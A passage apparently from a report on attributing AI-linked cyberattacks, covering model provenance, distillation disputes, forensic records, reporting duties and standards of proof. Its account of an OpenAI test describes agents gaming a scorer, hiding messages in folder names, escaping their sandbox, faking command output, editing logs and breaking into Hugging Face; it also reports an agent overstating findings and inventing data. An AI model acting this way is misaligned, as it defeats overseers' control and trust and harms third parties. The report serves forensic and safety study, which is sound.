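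*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether text came from a particular model or one of its descendants. Models memorize data from late in training slightly better than data from early in training. If the developer shuffled the training data at random, text from the model or its descendants will be very slightly correlated with the order of that data, and the probability of such a correlation arising by chance can be calculated exactly. One version of the test needs only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), but the developer has to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. A version without retraining needs several hundred thousand tokens.

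The experiments used small research models, so it is unclear how well the test works on a large commercial model. The test also requires the developer's help, since nobody else is likely to know the order of the training data. In the port case, the Chinese company would have to run the test itself or give its training records to foreigners.

### Distillation and the American "watermarks"

In distillation, a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student picks up the teacher's knowledge, and often its phrasing and habits. It may even give the teacher's name when asked what it is. A test that compares models' answers can therefore match two models that share no weights.

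Comparing weights would usually show whether a model is a copy of another or a student trained on its outputs. A copy's weights are close to the original's, while those of a student that started from its own random numbers are not. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, but the leading American ones mostly keep theirs secret. If a published Chinese model is suspected of deriving from a secret American one, only the American company can make the comparison, and outsiders would have to trust its result.

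This matters because the American government has accused much of the Chinese industry of distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms..." (The Next Web, September 2026). Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba to the Senate Banking Committee in June.

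Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made a more specific claim in a television interview on 21 July. He said that American models' watermarks had turned up on many Chinese models, according to *AI丨美將調查華涉蒸餾美模型 貝桑:或制裁中國*, an article in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報. He raised the possibility of sanctions over what he called theft. The article mentions no test, and he does not name the models in it.

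The strength of this evidence depends on what Bessent meant by "watermarks". In the technical sense, a watermark is a pattern that a developer creates by making its model use certain words slightly more often. Readers don't notice the pattern, but software can detect it. If a Chinese model's outputs contained an American developer's watermark, that would be good evidence that the Chinese model had learned from the American model's outputs. But Bessent may have meant something looser, such as a Chinese model identifying itself as Claude. That is much weaker evidence, because a model can pick up the name from the large amount of American chatbot text on the internet.

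Even a real watermark would not show how the Chinese developer got the text. The developer could have queried the American model through hidden accounts, bought a dataset from someone else or collected the text from public websites. The American vendor's account records would be better evidence of deliberate distillation than anything in the Chinese model's answers.

The Chinese replies mostly dealt with other points. 信報 reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said the gains of its new Kimi K3 model came from an original architecture and not from distilling existing models. In *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), a response to Bessent in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the trade researcher Zhou Mi attributed Bessent's remarks to American anxiety about China's progress. Reuters reported in "China taps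 US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

The officials have a point. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese companies have probably done a fair amount of it, but people disagree about how much it has helped them. In the same Reuters report, an American official calls it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

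The accusation weakens other evidence an investigator might use. If Washington is right, models from six large Chinese companies may well resemble American ones. Suppose Washington then blamed China for the port attack because the fragments looked like the output of a Chinese model. Beijing could cite Washington's earlier accusation and reply that the fragments might just as well have come from the American teacher model.

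### From a model to whoever used it

Even proof that the port attackers used the Chinese open-weight model would not show who ran it.

Knowing which developer made a model can do little to identify the attacker, as in a case published in July 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker used a DeepSeek model, through a free agent framework called Hermes Agent, to look for weaknesses in other people's systems. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), an analysis by the security company Tenable, reports that Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was one Chinese-speaking person in the city of Zhuhai.

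A badly configured agent gave the operator away by exposing its whole workspace to the internet, including session logs, target lists and the credentials for the operator's online services. Such credentials can be more useful than any fingerprint, because the company that issued them can look up the customer. DeepSeek could do this if the operator used its service rather than a downloaded copy of its model, but that would not suggest that DeepSeek took part.

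#### GTG-1002

Anthropic was in a much better position to trace the espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets that it made public in November 2025. Claude's weights are not public and the attackers used it through Anthropic's service, so there was no doubt about which model they had used. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. The attackers had got into a handful of their targets.

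The operators had told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and allowing it to continue.

Those short interventions are valuable for attribution because the vendor has the operators' own timestamped instructions and can compare them across accounts. The vendor can also see what the operators wanted and whom they planned to attack next.

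Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. Its report describes each phase of the attack but does not give the evidence connecting the accounts to the Chinese state, so readers have to take the report's most politically important claim on trust. The attribution may well be correct. Anthropic had information that outsiders lack, and publishing some of it would show attackers how the company detects them.

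In the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), readers discussed a critic called djnn, who had asked for technical traces that defenders could look for on their own networks. One commenter pointed to Anthropic's finding that the attackers had relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and wondered whether the traces djnn wanted were what people needed.

Both sides have reasonable arguments. Targets could have used the traces to confirm that an intrusion had happened, which matters a lot when the only report of it comes from one company. But the traces would probably have done little to show that a state was behind it, since thousands of people use the same tools. Outsiders would have needed the account evidence to show that.

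Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude. Its records would not include any work the group did by hand or with other companies' models. Claude's reports were also not fully reliable, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. Anyone who reconstructs an attack from an agent's notes has to check them against the victim's systems.

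#### Taiwan

The Israeli security company Dream had to work largely from such notes when it reconstructed the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government. It announced its findings in August without naming the country, which the Financial Times identified. Dream had found an archive of about 160 megabytes online. The archive contained 1,395 files from the attackers' workspace, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, and documented twelve waves of attack. Tenable dates the waves to 1–4 July.

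Dream could reconstruct the campaign in detail from these files. The agents had mapped 21 connected government systems, broken into 85 accounts and taken at least 2,564 personnel records. Up to eight agents ran at once, and they looked up new techniques when an approach failed. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack the day after Dream's announcement. According to Reuters' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026), the ministry described a combination of manual work and AI agents from an "overseas source" and did not mention China. The ministry's confirmation makes it unlikely that the agents had invented the whole campaign, though the detailed figures still come from Dream.

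Even this archive did not reveal which model ran, though some press coverage obscures this. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* refers to open-source models, but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, which an operator can connect to a downloaded model or a commercial one. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* mentions eight AI models, but apparently means the eight agents, which could all have run on the same model.

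The best-known clue to the attackers' origin is that the operators' internal communications were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. The stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, which only helps to identify the victim. The Simplified Chinese is some evidence of who the attackers were, but Singapore also uses that script, and a model can write in it for anyone. Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that experts told CNN a link to China was highly probable, but that neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm where the attack came from.

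Tenable considered three explanations: a state operation, a contractor or patriotic hacker with looser links to the state, and a false flag. It thought the contractor or patriotic hacker most likely, with a state operation close behind. Besides the language, it relied on the choice of targets, which went from a government portal to the nuclear safety agency and energy companies. These targets fitted earlier Chinese espionage against Taiwan. The inference is reasonable, but somebody imitating China would choose much the same targets. Tenable also points out that Dream is the only company to have published an analysis of the archive.

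The archive should contain a lot of text that passed through the model between 1 and 4 July, including the names of internal systems and the agents' own notes. Vendors may be able to find the account by searching their logs for this text, much as in Chocron and colleagues' protocol but without planting anything. If every large vendor searched honestly and found nothing, the attackers probably ran the model themselves. Vendors would need to have kept their July logs, and someone would have to give them the text to search for. Dream declined to share the data when Reuters asked for it.

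## Logs, weights and who can refuse to hand them over

Once investigators suspect a company, most of the remaining evidence is on that company's computers, and few outsiders have a right to see it. In the port case, an American developer could search its test logs within days and still refuse to show them to investigators from the three countries.

### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors, such as flaws in the agent's training data or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), are present before anyone uses the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more permissions than it needs, or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent interprets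 information, makes decisions or carries them out. One incident can have causes in all three groups. If a malicious web page gets an agent to send out private data, the page is a contextual factor, and poor filtering of what the agent reads is a system factor.

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools so they can determine what caused an incident. Investigators also need to hear from staff if they have to determine who is responsible. The evidence lifetimes in this table are rough because they depend on each company's practices.

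| Record | Usual holder | How long it lasts | What it can establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs, including the model's written reasoning | The vendor for calls to the model, the operator for the rest | Weeks or months; nothing if logging was off | Which account and model acted, and in what order |
| System prompts and settings | The operator and the vendor | Until the next change, unless someone saves old versions | What the agent's instructions were and which safeguards were off |
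| Tool records, such as commands and network traffic | The operator, the owner of the tool, the victim | Days to months | What the agent did, whatever its own notes say |
| The exact weights | The developer; anyone, for an open-weight model | Years, if the developer keeps that version | Whether this model could have written the recorded text, and how often it behaves this way |
| Training history | The developer | Years | Where a tendency came from |
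| Staff testimony | Everyone involved | As long as people remember and are willing to talk | What people knew, ordered or ignored |

Investigators often want activity logs before any other evidence, but logs are among the first evidence to disappear. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to delete the text of calls to its models after 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. If an intrusion goes unnoticed for two months, the logs of its early stages may already be gone.

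Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank AI evidence by how fast it decays. The contents of the chips' memory come first, since the next request may overwrite them. The full text the model was working from is usually lost when the request ends, unless somebody logged it. Weights and training data are among the most stable evidence. They advise first collecting the shortest-lived evidence within reach, even if something more durable would prove more.

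The most durable evidence often explains an incident best, and the developer usually has it. The party harmed first is often least able to obtain it.

### One incident, three investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. A white-box investigator has the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model. A grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts and tool records of one deployment, but not the model's internals. A black-box investigator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and has to ask for anything else.

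Their worked case is an invented financial advice firm that uses another company's model as an assistant. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. Somebody might have poisoned the training data, corrupted the database from which the assistant looks things up, or slipped instructions into a document. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be to blame. Three parties investigate:

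- The model's provider has white-box access. It traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the data used for the model's final training, and reports this with high confidence.
- The firm has grey-box access. It compares prompts, database entries and tool records, and finds that the suspicious database entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. It has medium confidence in its reconstruction.
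- The regulator has black-box access. It can show that the assistant behaved harmfully again and again, but cannot tell whether the cause was in the model or in its inputs. By the time it asks, the provider has updated the model. Its confidence is low.

The case illustrates the framework well but cannot test it, because the people who invented the case also chose its results. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the framework on a set of real investigations.

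It also leaves out that the investigator with the best access often has the most to lose, a problem that would dominate a dispute between governments. In the worked case, the provider blames its own training data, which makes the finding easy to believe. If the provider had blamed the firm's database instead, the firm could have checked its own records but not the model, and the regulator could have checked neither.

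### Why running it again may give a different result

Giving the same model the same task again may not confirm an account of an incident, even if the account is correct. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a second run makes the same choice as the first 99.9% of the time, the chance of reproducing a 10,000-token session exactly is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. One different word near the start can send an agent to a different file, and from there to a different server.

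Investigators can remove some of the randomness from a rerun by fixing the way the model picks tokens. They would still need the same model version, settings, databases and tools, and a vendor may have changed any of these without announcing it. They cannot reproduce the week of the July 2026 incident, because the agents were also reading one another's messages and exploiting flaws that their victim has probably fixed since.

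Repeated runs can help investigators find out why a model acted. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that Anthropic reran the exercises after its own incidents. Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked significantly less often when the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised. Such experiments measure a model's tendencies and what changes them, but investigators still need the original logs to establish what one agent did on a given day.

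Investigators can check the logs against the weights without repeating the session. *TOPLOC* is a method that records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text. Someone else with the weights can later pass the recorded text through the model, compare the fingerprints and find out whether anyone changed the model or the prompt. This takes a fraction of the original computation, but it only works if someone recorded the fingerprints when the text was generated.

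### How to show that nobody altered the records

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. With the widely used SHA-256 method it is 64 characters long, whether the file is a one-line log or the weights of a large model. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Investigators can use hashes as follows:

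1. They copy the record and compute its hash immediately.
2. They give the hash to someone outside the company's control, who notes the time.
3. Whoever receives the copy signs for it, recomputes the hash, and writes down when and why they had it. This is the chain of custody.
4. Anyone who doubts the record later can compute the hash again and compare.

The hash of a set of weights reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a developer could give the hash to a rival government without losing a trade secret.

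A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If a company edits its logs on Monday and hashes them on Tuesday, the hash will match the edited logs. To prevent this, companies can routinely deposit hashes with an outside party, before anything has gone wrong. If each hour's hash also covers the previous hour's hash, the company cannot rewrite one hour without changing every hash after it, and the outside copies would expose the change. The company could still have left something out of the logs in the first place.

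Weights are a fixed file, but an agent's memory and databases keep changing, so investigators have to save snapshots of them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think the biggest gap is the lack of what they call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it. Without it, an outsider who tests a vendor's model after an incident has to assume that the model hasn't changed.

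### The Hugging Face intrusion from both sides

OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion, published on 26 August 2026, begins its account in May. OpenAI's agents trained and took tests in isolated environments, where they could install software only through Artifactory, a package store on the company's own systems. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May agents were also using a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

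On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator rights. They preserved the storage, closed the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

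The agents had a new board running on 8 July, with messages now hidden in folder names, and they got onto the internet again the same day. On 10 July an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return confidential files when they processed it. Later that day another agent got a server to run its commands.

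After that, the agents sent their instructions through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, which the hijacked machines checked every five seconds. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

On its side, Hugging Face saw real users' logins, strange datasets, and its own servers fetching commands from its own website. Lemieux and Abouzeid, drawing on the company's forensic account, report that its security software combined the first signals into a coherent picture but did not rate the alert as urgent or call the team on duty. Fortune (2026) reported that the commercial models that refused much of the analysis were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

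On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

Two days later an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were breaking into its research systems. This break-in was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but staff investigating it found an account on an outside storage service where agents had been leaving files, including Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI warned Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

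The attribution is secure because OpenAI also had transcripts of its agents carrying out the attack, and because a company has little reason to confess to a break-in it did not commit. These matches alone would have proved little, since a forger could have planted the name of an OpenAI server and the files in the storage account were public. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face would have had only the server name and the storage account, which OpenAI could have dismissed as a false flag.

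OpenAI might also have taken much longer to find out. The alarm that led it to Hugging Face went off because its agents were still breaking into things a week later.

### What METR could examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

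Greenblatt (2026) summarised the investigation under the same title. The team had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, almost all from 7 to 13 July, and could speak to staff. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own inquiry and the planned repairs from the investigation. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had chosen the dates. That period did not include the warnings in May and June or the break-in on 19 July.

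METR's team could not question the main model, a research prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. To get through the transcripts in time, the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. METR's access was somewhere between grey-box and white-box, because the team could read the main model's private reasoning, which few outsiders see, but could not use the model.

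Even so, it learned that an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 set up the July message board after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours. Within four hours of the start, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its answers and could produce the answer to any task.

The test's published paper had led the agents to believe, wrongly, that the scorer also checked their method. They therefore didn't simply hand in the answers, and much of the effort on the board went into making cheating look legitimate. Agents that had already seen an answer described themselves as "poisoned". Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that hidden code would report back on how the scorer worked.

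The Hugging Face attack grew out of this. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The most common purpose was to trick the scorer, but some agents tried to get the solution to a particular task, or credentials and machines they could share. The research prototype was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

OpenAI's figures may explain why the tests produced so much cheating. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work.

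#### Why the explanation stays less certain

Hugging Face may be partly right that the agents were after the answers, since 700 agents may have had different reasons. But Hugging Face had to infer a motive from what the agents took, while METR and OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning. That reasoning is better evidence but not proof. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat it as the agent's account of itself, because experiments have shown that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached a decision.

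Their evidence table gives most incidents a high rating for who acted, but only one gets a high rating for why. It rates the explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion "medium (contested)". The other two entries that draw on a government or independent investigation also get a medium for explanation, while six of the eight that rest only on a developer's statement get a low. This pattern is partly a result of the scoring rules, which reserve a high rating for explanations with controlled experiments or independent corroboration. It still makes sense, because a developer can establish from its logs that its model acted, but outsiders cannot test its theory of why.

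Some transcripts also contained false results, because the agents had learned to make it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. METR found such results in more than 7% of the transcripts it examined, and all the examples it saw were obvious tests. In one, the agent appeared to print the word "REAL" and then pause, but there was no pause and the output was "SPOOFTEST".

Agents also edited some action logs later, but did not reach the source of the transcripts. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means only these later edits. Either way, an investigator should compare an agent's transcript with network records and the victim's logs, and developers should keep logs where agents cannot write to them. Hashing a log helps detect changes made after the hash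 was taken, but not edits an agent had already made.

#### What came out later

OpenAI's account grew over five weeks. On 21 July it described "a combination" of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that the company had mentioned two of them, which left open whether there were more. On 28 July OpenAI said the more capable model was a prototype it had never intended to release. It first described the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The technical report published at the end of August names only two models in the Hugging Face intrusion. It also describes a third, related to OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, that helped take over OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

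The July statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That was true of the alarm on 19 July, but OpenAI had not noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on.

Hugging Face also revised its account, replacing a firm statement about answer keys with one about apparent connections. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes are not a failure if the companies date them and make them openly. That seems right, but the possibility of revision is also a reason for governments not to base a public accusation on the first version.

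California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", November 2026). OpenAI had already conceded in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal documents and question staff under oath, for instance about the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. METR had no such powers, and its terms excluded the subject.

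### Reporting duties and where they stop

OpenAI went public two days after its alarm. It is less clear that any AI law obliged it to tell anyone.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, and LawAI doubted that the July breach met that part. It is also unclear whether the law's exception for tests designed to elicit such deception applies, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking.

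New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it takes effect only in January 2027.

In the European Union, the duties depend on the kind of system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several useful provisions for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 12 requires automatic logging, Article 18 covers documentation and Article 19 covers the keeping of logs. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to inform the provider and the authorities. Logs must be kept for at least six months, far longer than OpenAI's 30 days. However, an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

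Under a separate set of rules, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is doubtful whether the rules cover a prototype that OpenAI never released, though GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale. A draft of the Code called for a "root cause analysis" of incidents, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to do one or what information to use.

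The Commission can also demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give it leverage over companies that want to sell in Europe but little over a company that has no business there.

Each of these laws requires a developer to report to the authorities in the jurisdiction that passed it. None gives a foreign government the right to see the logs. If one of the three ports were in Brazil, the Brazilian government could learn of a report made to California only if California or the developer chose to share it.

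Other laws restrict sending evidence abroad. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without the government's permission. American law generally bars American providers from giving the content of customers' messages directly to a foreign government, unless that government has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain's and Australia's do. Other governments have to make a formal request for legal assistance, which can take months, and the logs may be gone by then. So a company in either country may be telling the truth when it says the law requires it to refuse.

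### Looking without taking a copy

Developers have three serious reasons to keep investigators away from their records.

One reason a developer may withhold evidence is to protect trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss, but readers cannot follow the reasoning behind the conclusions. OpenAI redacted far less from the Hugging Face study. That may be because what agents did during a break-in reveals less to competitors than how a company speeds up its research, although two cases are weak evidence for this.

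User privacy is a stronger objection to handing over logs than to handing over weights, because a vendor's logs contain the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the incident. Courts have not accepted this as a reason to withhold everything. In November 2025, a judge in the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI overruled the company's objections and ordered it to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Investigators of a port attack would need much less data, because they could have the vendor search for particular text from the victims' machines, as in the marker method.

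National security is the hardest reason for refusal to answer. A hacking agent's logs may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and a vendor's records may show what its own government's agencies were doing. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, which makes them a kind of weapon, and no government would let a rival's experts take them away.

Supervised inspection is meant to get round this by bringing the investigator to the evidence. In the simplest version, which METR has used, investigators visit the company's offices, read the records there and leave with notes that the company has checked. Companies can allow this today. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. But the company sets the dates, the questions and the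 redactions, and the investigators need its goodwill to be invited back. Beijing would also have little reason to accept an American organisation's word about an American company, so a dispute would probably need inspectors whom both sides had agreed on.

Another approach is to test the weights without revealing them to investigators. Some chips have a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read, and they can sign a statement of which program ran there. The developer would load its encrypted weights into this area, and the chip would check them against a hash deposited before the incident. It would then run a test both sides had agreed on, such as whether the model was likely to have written a recovered text, and release only the result. Each side would have to trust the chip's maker, though, and the best AI chips come from American companies.

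Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust a chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. The proof is a zkSNARK, which anyone can check quickly without seeing the model's weights. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. That is far too much for every response a vendor sends, but it would hardly matter for the few dozen in dispute after an attack on three countries' ports.

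These tools can confirm that a developer's model was involved much more easily than they can rule it out. A proof can show that a particular model wrote a particular text. To show that none of its models wrote the text, a developer would need a complete list of them and complete logs for each. Routinely depositing hashes would help, because it takes little effort and would stop a company from rewriting its logs after an attack. But the hashes would not show that the list was complete, and even an honest company can get that wrong. OpenAI reported that all the prototype's relatives had been shut down by 23 July, then found another one six days later. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of its four incidents.

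## How strong the evidence must be

Suppose the investigators of the port attack have collected what records they can, and companies and governments have refused to hand over the rest. The governments of the three countries must then decide whether they have enough evidence to accuse anyone. Intelligence agencies, domestic courts and the International Court of Justice (the UN court for disputes between states) developed their standards of proof for different purposes, and evidence that easily meets one standard can fall well short of another.

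### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies try to separate how likely a claim is to be true from how good the basis for that judgement is. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, assigns ranges to words for likelihood, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Agencies rate the basis for a judgement separately, as low, moderate or high confidence. An analyst might think it very likely that China ran an attack on a port but have low confidence in that judgement because the whole case depends on one informant.

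A study from the National Intelligence University found that agencies set confidence levels mainly by the quality of their sources. Some also consider how many assumptions they have made, how hard the question is and whether someone could be deceiving them. Security companies have adopted these levels. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence requires good reporting from several sources, few gaps or assumptions, and a low potential for deception. The port investigators could hardly meet that last condition while a false flag was one of their main hypotheses.

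Analysts are not allowed to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The university's study suggests why, since senior officials had trouble understanding such sentences. Low confidence describes the evidence, so it can accompany any conclusion. American agencies, for example, have reached opposing conclusions about where COVID-19 came from, several of them with low confidence.

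Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* mentions a debate about whether the likelihood terms, which suit forecasts, can also describe past events. They can, as long as readers understand that a claim such as "China ran the attack" is already either true or false, and that the percentage reflects what the analyst knows.

The public rarely learns either judgement. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official government accusations mentioned evidence and only a few gave a level of confidence or likelihood.

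### Civil and criminal proof

In most civil cases in English-speaking countries, the claimant wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than false. The court will probably apply this standard in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally refuse to put a number on that, but legal scholars usually assume a probability above 90%.

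Prosecutors can bring charges on much less. An American grand jury needs only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the accused committed the crime. The charges over the Sony attack and Olympic Destroyer therefore show what American prosecutors believed they could prove, but they have not had to prove it because none of the accused has stood trial.

### The Corfu Channel mines

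The first case that the International Court of Justice decided on the merits involved an unidentified attacker. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. By the British count, 44 men died and 42 were injured.

In the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain made three accusations against Albania, each claiming less than the one before. It first alleged that Albania had laid the mines, but offered no evidence. It then argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen sailors loading mines onto the ships a few days earlier. The Court found that this evidence fell short of the certainty that so grave a charge required. Finally, Britain argued that Albania must have known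 about the mines, whoever laid them.

This argument succeeded on circumstantial evidence. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers in May. Court-appointed experts estimated that the mines took at least two hours to lay, within about 500 metres of the shore. When the experts had a blacked-out boat sail past an Albanian look-out post on a moonless night, observers there could hear its engine from 1,800 metres away. Albania's behaviour afterwards also counted against it. It protested loudly about British ships in its waters but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry.

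The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions without learning who had laid the mines. It reasoned that because a state has exclusive control of its territory, a foreign victim often cannot obtain direct proof of what happened there and should have more freedom to rely on inference. But it also held that the inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt, and that control of the territory alone does not prove that the state knew what happened there or shift the burden of proof to it.

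The Soviet judge, Sergei Krylov, thought even this too lenient. In his dissenting opinion, he doubted that indirect evidence could establish a state's responsibility, and wrote that such a finding affects the state's honour. His rule would make most secret operations impossible to punish, since a state that hides its part well leaves only indirect evidence.

A developer controls its logs about as completely as Albania controlled its coast, so there is a good case for giving the victims of an AI incident the same freedom to rely on inference. But a company may know something its government doesn't. If the port attack came from an American test, investigators might show that the developer's monitoring must have raised an alarm, much as the experts showed that the look-outs must have heard the minelayers. That would be little evidence that anyone in Washington knew about it.

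Britain had also gathered evidence by force. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, with an aircraft carrier standing by. Britain argued that it had to secure the mines before somebody removed them. The Court rejected this defence, partly because only the most powerful states could use a right to intervene for evidence, but it still relied on what the sweep found. A government that hacked into a foreign developer to copy its logs would probably meet the same objection, but might still be able to use the logs as evidence.

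### Bosnia and Myanmar

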